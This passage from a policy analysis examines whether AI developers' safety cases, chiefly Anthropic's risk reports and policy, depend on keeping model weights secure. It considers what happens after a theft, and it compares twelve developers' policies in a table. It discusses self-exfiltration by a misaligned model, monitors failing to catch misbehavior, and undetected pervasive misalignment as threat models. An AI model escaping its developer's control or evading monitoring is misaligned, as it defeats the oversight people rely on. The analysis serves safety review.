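The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests give his doubts about detection some support. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic didn't find the January break-in until August. But these break-ins happened during tests, not ordinary internal use, so they don't show that Anthropic would miss an escape.

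His objection about harm is more important for a safety case. Anthropic classes self-exfiltration as irreversible, so noticing the escape afterwards wouldn't restore the containment claim. The developer could warn others, and cloud companies might shut the copy down if they found it. Apart from those responses, "mitigated" can only mean that the copy achieves little, which is the April argument about limited abilities. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic expects its models to keep improving rapidly.

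A control safety case couldn't use sub-claim 5.3 anyway, because such a case assumes that the model consistently looks for a way to cause a catastrophe and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic covers this possibility in its sixth claim, on unknown pervasive misalignment, where it says only that harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Mowshowitz disputes even that, because people are unlikely to have mitigated a problem they failed to detect. Anthropic rates the risk as low largely because it considers such misalignment very unlikely. That is an alignment argument, so a control case can't use the rating.

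The rating is also hard to trace to the claims. Anthropic raised it to "low" in August, but according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thinks its arguments probably still support "very low". The increase was a sensible precaution after the year's security incidents, but it means a reviewer can't work out from the eight claims how much the rating would change after a theft.

### What happens to the argument after a theft

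The policy does not suspend a risk report after a theft. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. Between reports, it issues an additional analysis only for a new model, either when it releases one significantly more capable than those it has already analysed or within 30 days of deciding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A theft makes an old model more dangerous without changing it, so it does not trigger an additional analysis.

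Each report also has a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If somebody steals the weights the day after that date, that report needn't mention the theft. The next report may come six months later, so the policy allows about seven months to pass before a published risk assessment accounts for the theft. Anthropic would probably act much sooner, and other rules may oblige it to tell regulators within days, but readers could keep citing the old ratings in the meantime.

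The April update has a short section on observations that could change its assessment. Anthropic discusses only new training runs there, because much of its evidence concerns alignment, which is sensitive to the details of training. This makes sense for claims about alignment, but a claim about whether monitoring would catch misbehavior needs a second trigger for reassessment, because the evidence for it can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

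The policy also leaves open what Anthropic should do after a theft. It says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer, even where none of its specific commitments applies. That allows the right response to a theft but doesn't require it. Anthropic also promises to keep its safety practices in line with its latest risk report or to report changes, but this doesn't help much, because the practices could stay exactly as described and still protect Anthropic less well after a theft.

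### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each policy commits the developer to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against more sophisticated thieves. Each policy also names conditions under which the developer would stop developing or deploying its models because its safeguards are too weak for the risks.

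On a generous reading, those conditions cover theft, because a theft shows that security was insufficient. A developer could reply that it has since fixed the flaw and that its mitigations are sufficient again. A reviewer should ask who decides whether they are, how quickly, and whether the model keeps running in the meantime.

A commitment to protect weights also gives a control argument only limited support. A developer can promise good security because a stolen model could help someone build a weapon, without ever saying that its argument about misaligned models assumes the security holds. Anthropic's policy has this gap. For OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the quickest check is to find the passage in the current framework on models that might undermine human control and see whether any security requirement is attached to it. If security appears only under weapons, hacking or other misuse,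 the reviewer should put all six questions to the company directly.

METR's comparison dates from 2025 and describes the policies as a group, so it isn't enough to answer these questions for a single company. Such a summary can also go out of date quickly. For example, Anthropic had committed under its previous policy to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In February 2026, it replaced that commitment with separate company plans and industry-wide recommendations.

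The table's first column covers only the policy's row on misaligned AI and the general rules that apply to it. The February column covers Anthropic's summary of its findings, and the last column covers METR's summary of the twelve policies.

| Question | Anthropic's policy 3.4, July 2026 | Risk report, February 2026 | Mythos Preview update, April 2026 | Risk report, August 2026 | Twelve developers' policies, 2025 |
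|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the assumption stated? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated as a condition of the rating | Not among the eight main claims | Not stated; protecting weights is a commitment |
| Against which attacker? | Not stated | Not stated | Most non-state attackers; not states or insiders who can request access | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies; not states or sophisticated insiders | Increasingly sophisticated thieves |
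| With what evidence? | Not stated | Not stated | Ten controls; no results of attempted thefts | Ten controls; caveats on six redacted | Not stated |
| Which claims depend on it? | Not stated | The rating for known weapons | The self-exfiltration rating, weakly | Not stated in the main claims | Not stated |
| What suspends the case? | Not stated; only new models trigger an early analysis | Not stated | Not stated; new training runs may prompt a new analysis | No theft trigger in the policy that governs it | Insufficient mitigations |
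| What happens next? | Not stated; a pause is optional | Not stated | Not stated | A pause is optional under the policy | A halt to development and deployment |
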